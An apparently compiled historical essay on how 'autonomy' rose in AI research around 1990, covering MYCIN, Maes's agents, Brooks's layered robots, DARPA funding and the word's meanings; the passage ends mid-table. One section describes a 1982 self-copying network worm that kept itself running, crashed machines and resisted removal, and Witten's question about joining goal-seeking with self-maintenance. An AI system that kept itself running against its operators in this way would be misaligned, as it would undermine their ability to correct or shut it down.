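# Autonomy in AI research: its rise around 1990, its meanings, and its consequences for safety

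## AI before 1990 and the questions behind the word "autonomous"

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, autonomy is a system's ability to work out what to do and do it without a person directing each step. A robot that finds its own way around a building has some of this ability, and so does a program that works for hours on a task its user described in one sentence. Such systems were exceptions for most of the field's first three decades, when the typical AI program took a question and returned an answer. Around 1990, a growing part of the field turned to machines and programs that sense, decide and act on their own, and "autonomous" became the usual word for them.

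The word "autonomous" never had one agreed meaning. A machine can run without its user and still do only what its builders specified. It can also pursue a fixed goal by means nobody foresaw. These kinds of independence have different consequences for anyone who may need to correct the machine or switch it off.

### What the operator did

Classical AI, the dominant approach until the late 1980s, stored knowledge as explicit symbols and used them to reason and plan. Its best-known products included expert systems, programs that stored rules that human specialists used in their work. One of these, MYCIN, advised doctors on drugs for infections. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, records one session. It concerns a real patient, a 34-year-old man at Stanford with signs of meningitis, but his doctors did not base his treatment on the program's advice.

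MYCIN gave the user 43 numbered prompts. Some asked for a date or a yes or no, others for a row of laboratory values, such as the white cells, protein and glucose in the spinal fluid. At prompt 35, which asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the user typed WHY instead of an answer. MYCIN printed the rule behind the question and its author's name, Yu. Under this rule, if a patient more than ten days old has bacterial meningitis that began in hospital, has not had neurosurgery, and has no organisms visible on the stained sample, there is evidence for E. coli (weight 0.75), Klebsiella (0.5) and two other bacteria. After the user entered the patient's weight at the last prompt, MYCIN prescribed 3.5 grams of ampicillin every four hours and 119 milligrams of gentamicin every eight, both into a vein and never mixed in one bottle.

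The person at the keyboard was the operator, meaning the person who gives a running system its tasks and can intervene in what it does. The designer is the person or team that builds or trains the system before it runs, in this case the programmers and the specialists who wrote the rules. MYCIN had a little initiative, since it chose each question according to the conclusion it was working towards. But it had no contact with the patient, and its only facts were the ones somebody typed. The man had fallen ill in January 1977, more than a year before the session, and the delay made no difference to the program.

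*Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Maes, 1994) describes this arrangement in general terms. The operator recognises a problem, describes it to the system in symbols, receives a symbolic answer and carries it out. The operator also handles deadlines, interruptions and changes in the world.

### Maes's five contrasts

Maes, who worked at the Media Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), advocated a different kind of system, the agent. In Maes's definition, an agent tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment, which it perceives through sensors and affects through actuators. The environment is a room for a robot vacuum cleaner, a computer network for a program that searches for data, and a simulated world for an animated character. A goal may be a state to reach, a reward to maximise, or an internal need to keep within bounds. The agent is autonomous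 if it "decides itself how to relate its sensor data to motor commands" so as to serve its goals. It is adaptive if it gets better at this with experience.

Traditional AI systems, as Maes described them, each had one deep competence, such as medical diagnosis or chess, while an agent has many shallow ones that must work together. A robot, for example, has to move about, find its way, collect objects and keep its battery charged.

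Traditional systems were also closed, meaning that a person stood between them and the domain they reasoned about. An agent is open, with its own connection to the domain, where events are unpredictable, time is short and other agents, human or artificial, are also acting.

Without an operator, nobody poses the problem for the system. MYCIN handled one case at a time and stayed idle between cases. An agent has to monitor its environment and decide for itself which problem or goal to take up next, often when several goals conflict. For example, a robot guarding a set of offices at night has to recharge to finish its round, but it can't patrol while it is charging.

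Maes next contrasts classical researchers' interest in what a system knew with agent researchers' interest in what it did in its environment. On the agent view, it matters less that an agent can answer questions about how it solves a problem, or that a user can look inside and find the part responsible for a piece of behaviour. Maes accepted this loss of transparency, which looks more serious now than it did then. An agent's plan may exist only as a pattern that an observer notices, with no single structure in the machine that corresponds to it, whereas MYCIN's WHY command depended on such structures.

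The last contrast is that the knowledge in a traditional system stayed as its programmers had left it, while an agent should improve through experience. Maes's example is an assistant program that keeps statistics on the situations in which a user prints a document and offers to print when a similar situation comes up. Maes also counts it as "development" when a designer adds parts to a system that already works. This is a sensible way to build a robot, but it doesn't make the robot independent of its designer.

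The list is partisan, and Maes admitted a bias towards the work done at MIT. Classical AI had built a robot long before. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, collected the reports on a machine that researchers at SRI, a research institute in California, developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey could perceive and model its surroundings to a limited extent, plan a route and rearrange simple objects. According to *Shakey the Robot*, the first complete version dates from 1969 and was a vehicle with a television camera and other sensors, controlled by a computer over radio. The charge that classical AI systems were closed therefore fits expert systems and chess programs much better than it fits classical AI as a whole. Maes used Shakey as the example of a traditional robot, but criticized it for how it decided what to do, which was by updating an internal model and searching it for a plan.

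Maes's definition of autonomy also leaves out where an agent's goals come from, covering only the path from sensing to action. Many of the agents Maes described were autonomous in this sense even though the designer had built their goals implicitly into their structure, and nobody could change those goals without reprogramming the agents.

### Automatic machines and self-governing persons

By that standard, a thermostat seems to count as autonomous. It senses the temperature, acts on it and needs no help, and Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), credit it with considerable independence within its one small task. But most people would call it automatic. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, list the usual marks of an automatic system: some supervision, however slight; a fixed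 set of tasks; no learning; no ability to choose new goals; and predictable behaviour. By these criteria, even a driverless underground train is automatic. Reversing each item gives a first description of an autonomous machine.

The portrait is useful, but it combines properties that a robot can have separately, such as learning and working without supervision. Pianca and Santucci make learning the first level of artificial autonomy, whereas for Maes an agent can be autonomous without being adaptive.

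"Automaton" and "autonomous" both start from the Greek *autos*, self. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel, 2024) explains that an automaton moves by itself, while an autonomous being gives itself its *nomos*, its law. Spiegel doubts that the boundary is sharp, since a learning algorithm runs more independently of its programmers than a coffee machine does.

Self-legislation was first a political idea. Andrews Reath writes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) that a Greek city-state had autonomy if it had the authority to make its own laws and manage its affairs independently of any foreign power. When applied to a person, the word could be a reproach. In Sophocles' tragedy, the chorus calls Antigone *autonomos*, which the reference article *Autonomy* takes to mean that she has put her own judgment above the city's laws. Much later, Rousseau identified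 freedom with obedience to a law one prescribes for oneself, and Kant made this self-imposed law the basis of morality.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), modern philosophers hold that an autonomous person must be competent and act on authentic desires. Competence means being capable of rational thought and self-control. A desire is authentic if it is in some sense the person's own, which on influential accounts means that the person can reflect on it and endorse it. Philosophers disagree about exactly what this requires, partly because manipulation can corrupt the reflection as well as the desire.

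The engineering sense requires much less. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) traces it to industrial automation. On an assembly line, engineers fix both the goal and every step towards it, and "autonomous" at first meant only that a machine had more flexibility about the steps. If a foreign power appointed a governor over a conquered city, told the governor to collect the taxes and never sent another instruction, the city would run without day-to-day direction from abroad. It would then be autonomous in the engineering sense, but not in the Greek one.

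Some roboticists thought the weaker usage did harm. Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complained that AI and robotics used the word loosely, for properties that already had better names, and had thereby lost a concept they needed. In biology, law and ethics, the word meant making one's own laws. Smithers argued that robots would need this capacity, as well as self-regulation, to cope with situations they had never met. A roboticist could agree with him about the word's meaning and still reject his claim about what robots need.

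### The word before 1990

Engineers were already using the term for machines controlled from a distance. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, considered mechanical arms that would work on the moon at a command from earth. Guiding every movement by hand would work poorly because the signal takes time to travel and the operator cannot directly observe the machine's surroundings. Whitney (1968), in *State Space Models of Remote Manipulation Tasks*, noted that even operators close to the work had clumsy equipment and little feedback. One response was to let the machine make some of the decisions. Freedy, Hull and colleagues (1971), in *A Computer-Based Learning System for Remote Manipulator Control*, described an "autonomous control subsystem" that watched what the operator did in each situation, estimated conditional probabilities from it and then took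 over part of the control. A few years later Shaket, in *Study and development of techniques for automatic control of remote manipulators*, designed an "autonomous control system" for NASA in which the operator named a task and the system planned and carried out the movements. In all this work the operator still set the goal, while the machine decided some of the steps for reaching it.

Another precursor of autonomy in AI was the work on devices that kept themselves running in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In theoretical biology, Francisco Varela based his concept of autonomy on the living cell, which produces and maintains its own organisation.

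Before the wave of agent research had properly begun, Ian H. Witten tried to sort out these meanings in a technical report from the University of Calgary's computer science department, *In Search of "Autonomy"* (1985). He asked what it would mean for a machine to be autonomous and whether anyone had made progress since Grey Walter's robot "tortoise", which Walter described in a 1953 book. The university's catalogue dates the report to 1 December 1985, but one surviving text cites a work from 1987, so Witten may have revised it later. He pursued two strands of meaning from the Oxford dictionary, self-government and organic independence.

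Witten took self-government in a computer to mean setting goals and choosing how to pursue them. One of the closest examples was AM, Douglas Lenat's program for exploring elementary mathematics. When AM found very few examples of equal sets, it loosened the definition of equality and reached the idea of two sets having the same length, a first step towards numbers. But Lenat had given AM its overall aim, which was to maximise the "interestingness" of its concepts.

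Witten did not think this settled the matter against machines. The anatomist J. Z. Young had described brain cells that swell or shrink with the salt in the blood, and whose sensitivity sets how much water the body holds. If nature plants goals in animals this literally, it is unclear how a program with planted goals differs in principle. The argument works against anyone who judges autonomy by where a goal came from, but it is weaker against the philosophers' test of whether the agent endorses the goal. A thirsty person can decide not to drink, whereas AM had no way to decide that interestingness was not worth pursuing.

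Witten's examples of organic independence include the Homeostat, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby built to restore its own equilibrium after a disturbance, and several kinds of program that copy themselves, among them computer worms. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp described a worm that ran in segments on idle machines across a network. Each segment regularly signalled that it was still running. When one stopped signalling, the others found another idle machine and copied a new segment onto it, up to a total that the programmers had set. One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of machines crashed. Whenever they restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again.

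Witten grants that the worm had survival as a goal, but only in a weak sense, since it repaired damage but did not sense or avoid danger as an animal would. The code that kept it running was separate from the code that did useful work, such as displaying messages or sounding an alarm clock. Yet the worm was hard to remove, unlike far cleverer programs such as AM. According to Witten, nobody had tried by 1985 to combine goal-seeking with self-maintenance in one program, and Witten ends the report by asking what the combination would produce.

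### Independent of whom, in what respect, to what degree

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that independence has no fixed meaning until we know which kind of independence self-rule requires. For machines, we first have to ask whom the system is independent of. Shoch and Hupp's worm ran all night without an operator, but its designers had chosen its rules and its intended size. A system that learns may do things its designer did not specify, while an operator can still halt it at any moment.

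A machine can also be autonomous in different respects. It may choose its movements, choose which of several given goals to serve first, acquire goals nobody gave it, or keep itself running. Shaket's design had the first kind of autonomy and the worm had the last, but having either kind does not imply having the others.

The remaining question is how independent the machine is, and engineers have often tried to answer it with a scale. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, which is what a machine can do unaided, from self-directedness, which is its freedom from outside control. A single scale would merge the two. The early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA had them do. A failure would have been too great a loss, so a large team of engineers on Earth kept directing them in detail.

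## Why autonomy became prominent in AI research around 1990

The shift in AI research from question-answering programs to agents shows in the field's publications and conference names. These records date the shift well enough to test the usual explanations for it.

### When agents overtook expert systems

*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) measured how often different kinds of AI system appear in AI Topics, an archive that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) maintains. The study used about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017, of which about 11,000 were research documents. The rest were mostly media items from the last few years of the period, so the data for earlier years come only from the research documents.

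A panel of researchers from several disciplines first agreed on ten kinds of system. One was the "extractor", which searches a store of knowledge and returns what the user asked for. Expert systems and web search engines are both extractors. Another was the "agent", in roughly Maes's sense. Each kind had a list of typical terms, and a program searched titles, abstracts and other tags for them. The results are shares that add up to 100% across the ten kinds.

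Extractors accounted for about half of the research documents in the late 1980s and peaked around 1990. By 2000, agents had overtaken them and become dominant. The researchers also sorted the documents by technique. Knowledge representation and reasoning, the core of classical AI, accounted for almost half between 1980 and 1990, while work on systems of several agents peaked around 2000.

This count tracks use of the word "agent" rather than "autonomy". A researcher who relabelled an old program as an agent would have raised the count without building anything new. Rodney Brooks complained in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that some people used the word for a whole robot and others for one of the many small components inside a single mind. The documents counted came largely from AAAI's own conferences, computing magazines and general science journals, and not from the specialised meetings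 that agent researchers set up. New work would therefore have shown up only once it reached the mainstream, which may make the rise look later than it was.

The dates can also change with the list of search terms. In *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues searched the same archive by subject area and found that multi-agent systems peaked around 2010. They connected the peak with applications in autonomous vehicles and video games. Some of the same people worked on both analyses, yet the dates differ by ten years, so any exact date should be treated with caution. Both analyses show a decline in knowledge representation.

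Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then repeated their count on about 1,500 research documents on safety, which they selected with a list of more than 100 terms. In this set, extractors reached a share of more than 75% in the early 1990s, a few years after their peak in AI as a whole. Agents became prominent in AI in the late 1990s but peaked in the safety literature in the early 2000s. Knowledge representation showed a similar lag, from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s. The researchers estimated the delay at about five years and concluded that AI safety work reacts to whatever is already popular, whereas engineers more often consider safety from the start.

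The five-year figure is imprecise because 1,500 documents spread over nearly five decades leave few for any one year. "Safety" is also defined broadly here, to include privacy, trust and, most often, reliability, so an article on whether an expert system gives dependable answers counts as much as one on whether a robot will let someone switch it off. The count therefore supports a general lag between building a kind of system and studying its hazards, but it doesn't show when worries about autonomy in particular began.

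### New conferences and a new name

The dates of conferences and journals are firmer, and several of them have "autonomous" or "autonomy" in the title.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1987 | First workshop on artificial life, Los Alamos, New Mexico |
| 1989 | First workshop on Modelling Autonomous Agents in a Multi-Agent World, Cambridge, England |
| 1990 | First conference on AI, Simulation and Planning in High Autonomy Systems, Tucson, Arizona |
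| 1990 | First conference on the Simulation of Adaptive Behavior, Paris |
| 1990 | *Designing Autonomous Agents*, a collection that Maes edited |
| 1991 | First European Conference on Artificial Life, Paris, with proceedings entitled *Toward a Practice of Autonomous Systems* |
| 1994 | First issue of the journal *Autonomous Robots* |
| 1997 | First International Conference on Autonomous Agents, Marina del Rey, California |

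Robot engineers had started a little earlier. A conference on Intelligent Autonomous Systems met in Amsterdam in 1986, and in 1988 the journal *Robotics* became *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*. But the cluster between 1989 and 1991 stands out because the people involved came from such different fields. The Tucson meeting was for specialists in simulation and control, and the Cambridge one was for researchers who studied how several programs could cooperate or compete. Varela, who co-edited the 1991 artificial-life proceedings, based his concept of autonomy on the living cell.

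Participants put the beginning earlier still. Maes dates the new wave from 1985. Brooks says that a number of people were worrying about the organisation of intelligence from around 1984, and names Maes's collection as the most representative of their work. Anything that caused the start must therefore have been present by about 1985, although whatever made agents dominant by 2000 could have appeared later.

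### The expert systems boom and its end

One familiar explanation is that classical AI had failed. Maes wrote in 1994 that the public generally believed this, while many insiders felt the field was gaining new life.

Expert systems had raised many of the hopes for AI. In the 1980s companies used them to preserve the knowledge of skilled employees who were about to retire or lose their jobs. According to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a 1999 National Academies Press history of government support for computing, some companies reported large savings. Others found the programs "brittle" because a small advance in knowledge or change in practice could make them obsolete or too narrow to use. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, described expert systems as the first real commercial products of some 25 years of AI research, but it also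 found weaknesses that only fundamental breakthroughs could remove.

Expert systems were booming in 1984 and 1985, when the first researchers turned away from classical AI, so it is hard to argue that agents took their place after a collapse. Start-up companies were only beginning to appear, and the share of extractors in the AI Topics archive would keep rising for several years. Expert systems also remained in use afterwards, and a 1997 review estimated that there were more than 12,000 stand-alone ones. The business that suffered was LISP machines, which were expensive computers designed for the most popular programming language in AI. Ordinary workstations could soon do the same work.

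Disappointment with expert systems better explains what happened in the 1990s, when researchers and students were looking for something else to work on and work on agents was already under way. Its connection to autonomy is also less direct than it seems. A brittle expert system still had an operator who could notice that an answer made no sense, while a robot with the same weakness would have driven into a wall. Maes criticised classical AI for working on abstract and hypothetical problems, but made an exception for expert systems.

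### Brooks's case against planning robots

The new wave grew mostly out of dissatisfaction with existing robots. Brooks, who built robots at MIT, looked back at three earlier ones: Shakey, the Stanford Cart, and Hilare in Toulouse. All three built a model from their sensor data and planned inside it, which is the approach Maes criticised in Shakey. Brooks called this sense-model-plan-act. The planner could run on the model alone, without reference to the actual world.

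All three robots relied on the most powerful computers available, which stayed in the laboratory, but the robots were still very slow. Most of the computing time went into perception and building the model, and relatively little into planning or acting.

The researchers had also simplified the robots' surroundings. Shakey's rooms were bare except for large blocks and wedges, with different colours on different faces. Dark rubber baseboards separated the walls from a lighter floor, so the camera could find the room's corners and the robot could correct its estimate of its position. Hardly anything moved. In some experiments a "gremlin" secretly shifted a block, usually once in a run of many hours, and the robot might later detect that something had changed. The sun was the only moving thing the Cart had to handle, and the Cart failed because the moving shadows caused errors in its estimate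 of its position.

According to Brooks, researchers had assumed that they could solve the static case first and then move on to a changing world. Nobody extended these robots in that way. Twenty years after Shakey, he wrote, no mobile robot working in a more general setting, such as an office, had matched everything Shakey did. This is good evidence that the old approach had stalled. But Brooks's own robots had not matched Shakey either, so it is no evidence that his approach could do better at the same tasks.

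Brooks thought the computers themselves had led AI astray. Turing had considered a machine with cameras, microphones and limbs, then settled on games and codebreaking because they needed little contact with the outside world. After the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, searching through possible solutions became the field's main tool. LISP made search easy to program, since a dozen lines could replace hundreds in the older machine code. Each new generation of computers could search a larger space, which felt like progress. From the late 1960s, time-sharing let a researcher work on a program at a terminal all day, whereas connecting it to sensors and motors slowed its development at least tenfold.

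A few demonstrations seemed to justify leaving the connection for later. In 1963 Roberts, at MIT, wrote a program that turned pictures of blocks into clean line drawings and matched them to stored shapes. It worked because Roberts had controlled the lighting, the paint and the background. Others took the program as proof that computers could extract a description of a scene from an image, and wrote reasoning programs that started from such descriptions. Brooks noted that after nearly thirty years of further research, no program could produce equally clean lines from a natural image.

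Brooks described three lines of work that began to break with all this in the mid-1980s. Agre and Chapman held that most of what people do is routine and involves no planning. Rosenschein and Kaelbling showed that an observer can legitimately speak of a machine's beliefs and goals even if the machine handles no symbols for them while it runs. The designer can do the reasoning in advance and build only the result into the circuits. Brooks himself insisted on complete robots with real sensors in changing surroundings. He argued that full internal models of the world were impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action, and he built robots out of simple modules that did not use such models.

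The new robots depended less on an operator than MYCIN did, since nobody had to describe the world to them, but they depended at least as much on their designers. In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's approach, the designer might do all the reasoning about goals before the machine was switched on.

Brooks considered the obvious objection that planning robots were slow because computers were slow, but he did not believe that computer vision would ever deliver the models that planners needed. He was too pessimistic, since driverless cars now maintain detailed three-dimensional models of the traffic around them. But nobody could have built such systems in 1985, and a researcher who wanted a robot to keep up with a moving world had good reason to try something else. Brooks's argument also attracted attention quickly. In 1991 he shared the Computers and Thought Award, the prize for younger researchers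 at the main international AI conference, and *Intelligence Without Reason* was his award paper.

### Computers small enough to carry

By the mid-1980s, processors were cheap enough for builders to put a robot's computing on board, so the robot no longer had to stay near a separate computer. This is one of the few proposed causes of autonomy's rise that were clearly in place at the right time.

Small processors made it possible to build a self-contained robot. They also had a less direct effect, because their limits favoured methods that computed very little. The machines that Brooks credited to all three lines of work ran on combinatorial circuits, whose output depends only on their present input, plus a little timing circuitry. Such circuits need hardly any computing power. Researchers who wanted to keep the old planning methods had good reason to stay with the large machine in the laboratory.

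The history of cybernetics offers a rough test of how much hardware mattered. In the early 1950s Grey Walter built small robots that sought goals, kept themselves in balance and learned. Brooks thought they compared well with the imaginary vehicles the cyberneticist Valentino Braitenberg described three decades later in a book much admired by agent researchers. Walter's work led to no wave of autonomous robots at the time, for which Brooks gave two reasons. Walter had only miniature vacuum tubes to work with, and cybernetics had no way to describe behaviour at a level below the whole, so nobody could build a complex robot from simpler parts. By 1985 electronics had removed the first obstacle and the habits of computer programming had removed the second.

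In 1991, Brooks observed that researchers could still buy very few ready-made systems that connected sensors to a decent computer and the computer to motors, but he thought this was about to change. If he was right, better access to hardware also helps explain why robotics groups multiplied in the following years.

### What biology contributed

The titles of the new meetings often referred to animals and life, and Stewart Wilson called the new research the "animat approach", with "animat" short for "artificial animal". Maes describes the agent approach as highly inspired by biology, especially ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Ethologists hold that an animal's behaviour makes sense only in the environment it inhabits. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had made a similar point with the example of an ant whose path across a beach is complicated mostly because the beach is.

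Brooks based a research strategy on evolution. Human intelligence did not appear all at once, and other animals share much of what supports it, so it seemed sensible to study that foundation before attempting chess or medical diagnosis. He also saw risks in copying nature too closely, because evolution builds on whatever worked before and its solutions may be far from the best. Only some of the new work was inspired by biology, and the rest was engineering from first principles.

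Biology can't explain why the change came in the 1980s, because the relevant ideas were much older. Ashby had written in 1952 that one must model an organism together with its environment, and the ethologists' main ideas were decades old. But biology gave researchers who were already dissatisfied a different standard of success. A robot that wanders around an office without hitting anything is a poor achievement compared with what a doctor can do, but it is a start towards matching an insect. The comparison with animals also made autonomy seem the natural condition of an intelligent system, because animals have no operators.

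### Military and space money

From the 1960s to the 1990s, most American funding for AI came from the US Department of Defense through its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The work it funded included robots early on. SRI's AI laboratory, which built the robot Shakey, set out to develop automatons that could gather and transmit information in a hostile environment.

Robotics then lost much of its funding. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct and apparent military use. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for the British research council and was especially critical of robotics. An American panel raised some of the same questions. According to National Academies Press, DARPA moved funds out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. These cuts help explain why Shakey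 had so few successors in the following decade.

DARPA returned to the subject in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Program, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. Its three showpiece applications were to be a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, an airborne battle-management system for the Navy, and an autonomous land vehicle for the Army. Total federal spending on AI research, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The share spent on applied work rose from 58% to 69% over the same period.

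The land vehicle is the best evidence that funding pushed AI towards autonomy. Its first task was to follow a paved road in daylight, mainly by vision. According to Brooks, the first teams used the sense-model-plan-act scheme, in which the vehicle would build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead, plan a path along it and set its steering and speed accordingly. But nobody could recover an accurate model from the camera images, and the programs sometimes produced absurd results even with strong assumptions about the kind of road.

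DARPA expected demonstrations with all the processing done on board the vehicles. Under this pressure, teams at the contractor Martin Marietta and at Carnegie Mellon University independently gave up the three-dimensional model. Both teams' vehicles drove successfully using programs that picked out the region of the image that looked like road and steered to stay on it.

Brooks reasonably presented this as a vindication, since these teams had no stake in his argument. Their experience shows that having to control a moving vehicle by a deadline could force engineers to abandon classical methods, but it isn't evidence that DARPA had set out to replace classical AI. The agency was also paying for expert systems, about 60% of the programme's money was for industry, and more than 20 of the 30 prime contractors for software and AI were established defence firms. Two of the programme's three showpieces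 were meant to help people make decisions rather than to act alone.

The Carnegie Mellon team also returned to complete world models, which Brooks considered cumbersome and slow, for its next robot, the Ambler. The Ambler was a walking machine for exploring planets. This made the choice easier to defend, because a rover on Mars moves slowly through a landscape that mostly stays still, and one bad step can end the mission.

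Space agencies had the clearest practical need for machines that work without an operator. Signal delay made remote control awkward on the moon, and the delay is far longer on Mars, about 3 to 22 minutes each way depending on the planets' positions. A spacecraft in trouble has to act before instructions arrive. NASA had been interested in AI for similar reasons since the 1960s, when it gave an early grant to DENDRAL, an expert system in chemistry, because it wanted to land unmanned craft on other planets.

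The need was therefore much older than the wave of research and can't explain its timing. Space missions mattered more in the second half of the 1990s. NASA's first Mars rover landed in 1997, and in 1999 the agency let a program called Remote Agent control a spacecraft for a short time. The timing of military funding does fit, since DARPA announced its autonomous vehicle in 1983, before the dates that Brooks and Maes give for the new wave.

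### Networks and a textbook

Some of the agents that Maes described had no body and operated in computer networks, under names such as "software agents", "interface agents" and "knobots". Maes included among them Thomas Malone's system for distributing work among computers, in which programs bid for jobs as if in a market and no central scheduler assigns them.

Networks gave software agents an environment with the features that had made robots hard to build. It changed constantly, no single program could know all of it, and other people's programs were acting in it too. It was also far cheaper to work in, because a student didn't need to buy a motor or a camera. Researchers were already interested in multi-agent systems when they met in Cambridge in 1989, but the World Wide Web opened to the public only in 1991 and didn't attract large numbers of users until after 1993. The growth of networks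 therefore fits the later spread of interest in autonomy, and the peak in multi-agent research around 2000, better than the initial rise.

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the standard textbook. It organised all of AI, including search, logic and planning, around the design of agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues credit it with popularising the agent view in the 1990s. In 1998 Albertas Čaplinskas divided AI into three paradigms, "behaviourist, agent and artificial life", with no separate category for expert systems, which had led the field ten years earlier.

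Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook came too late to have started a trend that began in 1985, but it spread the vocabulary of agents to a generation of students and changed its meaning. Brooks and Maes had defined their robots and agents in opposition to classical planning, whereas the textbook taught that a planner was one kind of agent. Part of the growth in the use of "agent" in the AI Topics archive may therefore come from people who kept doing much the same work but had learned a new word for it.

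### What researchers and funders gained from the word

The problems with robots that relied on planning, the arrival of small computers and DARPA's renewed interest in vehicles can together explain why the work began in the mid-1980s. Networks, the textbook and the decline of expert systems can explain why it spread. None of these factors explains why so many people settled on the word "autonomous" for it.

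Weber and Suchman (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, write about autonomy as sociologists of technology, mainly concerned with autonomous weapons. They see the automation of warfare as the effect of particular practices, which people could change. They quote a US Defense Department roadmap that describes research as advancing from automatic systems under human control to autonomous ones that decide without human interaction, and they reject its implication that this advance is inevitable. They trace the idea of machine autonomy behind the automation of warfare through early cybernetics and behaviour-based robotics.

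If the same was true of AI around 1990, then the word "autonomous" was useful to the people who chose it over the alternatives. Brooks wrote that the new style of work had no generally accepted name. Some called it "reactive planning", which he thought a contradiction in terms, and he had tried "Robot Beings" and "Artificial Creatures". Maes listed "behavior-based AI", "bottom-up AI" and the animat approach. Most of these names describe a method or an analogy with living things, whereas "autonomous" describes something that a customer might want, and DARPA had already used it in the name of a vehicle. The word was also vague enough for a roboticist, a student of living cells and a designer of trading programs to share, and a funder could take it to mean a tank that needs no driver while a researcher took it to mean a theory of mind.

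Work on cars suggests that the label "autonomous" was a choice, because two programmes with overlapping technical problems were presented with different aims. DARPA was funding an autonomous land vehicle, intended to do without a driver, while European carmakers and universities were collaborating on the Eureka Prometheus Project. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe Prometheus as emphasising communication between vehicles and help for the driver, such as collision avoidance. Rehak argues that "autonomous driving" should be called automated driving, because people outside the car set the goals and the rules. He also argues that treating machines as independent agents distracts from the organisations that build and deploy them.

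The word "autonomous" plausibly attracted money, but this is an inference. Testing it would require comparing what funders asked for with what researchers offered, and finding out who used the word first. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) takes a similar approach to Defense Department calls for research proposals, focusing on those addressed to AI researchers, but it covers only 2007 to 2023. The relevant calls for the period when "autonomous" caught on are those from the 1980s.

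## Acting without an operator: how the new agents chose their actions

Most engineers who called a robot autonomous around 1990 meant that it could run without a person intervening. In *Autonomy* (2007), Tom Froese, Nathaniel Virgo and Eduardo Izquierdo reviewed how the word was used and found disagreement about how much human involvement it ruled out. Some writers even called a remotely controlled Mars explorer autonomous. Brooks used the word for robots that carried their own power and computing. Rolf Pfeifer required agents to function "without human intervention, supervision, or instruction". Five years before he complained about loose usage, Smithers also required an autonomous system to carry out particular tasks reliably in particular real environments.

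These tests can give different results. A battery-powered toy car that drives until it reaches a wall passes Brooks's test and arguably Pfeifer's, but not Smithers's. A welding robot could pass Smithers's test while plugged into the mains.

Brooks's version of autonomy came from a working rule in his laboratory that robots had to run without a link to another computer. Researchers loaded a program over a cable or plugged in a newly written memory chip, then switched the robot on and left it to run. The rule was demanding because onboard computing needs electricity, and the supply was limited. Brooks reports that Jon Connell, who worked in the laboratory, compared many mobile robots and found that each had about one watt available for computing per pound of weight.

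Froese and colleagues object that many artificial agents, and all organisms, meet such requirements almost trivially. A machine can meet them even if its designer has specified everything it does. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano thought such a machine could hardly be called "autonomous", since the experimenter largely dictates its behaviour.

This is a fair criticism of "no intervention" as a definition. But removing the operator was still a hard engineering problem, because somebody or something else had to do the operator's work. Much of that work was action selection, deciding what to do next when several goals and opportunities compete. Brooks gave the example of a robot inspecting a railway line. When it hears a train, getting off the track matters more than checking the last ten ties, but it still has to keep its balance on the way.

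### Brooks's layers

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) proposed the subsumption architecture, a way of controlling mobile robots. He wanted cheap robots that could wander among people with "no human intervention, advice, or control" and do useful work.

A sense-model-plan-act robot could not move until its builders had finished every stage, and improving one stage often meant changing the stages next to it. Brooks divided the program by behaviour instead. He listed eight levels of competence (0 to 7). At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. The higher levels ran from making maps to reasoning about how other objects behave. By 1986 he had built levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

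The designer first builds a complete robot that only avoids objects, debugs it thoroughly and never changes it again. The next layer adds wandering. It can read signals inside the avoiding layer and replace some of them with its own, while the avoiding layer keeps running. If the upper layer is too slow to respond, the lower one still steers the robot away from objects.

Each layer consists of small modules joined by wires. A module is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state according to its inputs. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module Brooks had written. The modules share no memory, and no module controls all the others. They send messages without waiting for confirmation of receipt, and messages often get lost.

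A wire from one module can interfere with another in two ways. If it ends at the other module's output, it inhibits that output, so that any message sent there during a preset time disappears. If it ends at an input, it suppresses the usual message and puts its own in its place. The main modules of the 1986 robot were these:

| Layer | Module | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sonar | Turns readings from 12 sonar sensors into a map of nearby obstacles |
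| 0 | Collide | Sends a halt signal if something is directly ahead |
| 0 | Feelforce | Treats each obstacle as pushing the robot away, and adds up the pushes |
| 0 | Runaway | Orders a move away when the total push is large |
| 0 | Turn, Forward | Rotate the robot, then drive it forward |
| 1 | Wander | Picks a new heading about every ten seconds |
| 1 | Avoid | Combines a desired heading with the pushes from obstacles |
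| 2 | Whenlook | Starts a search for a clear path when the robot has been idle for a few seconds |
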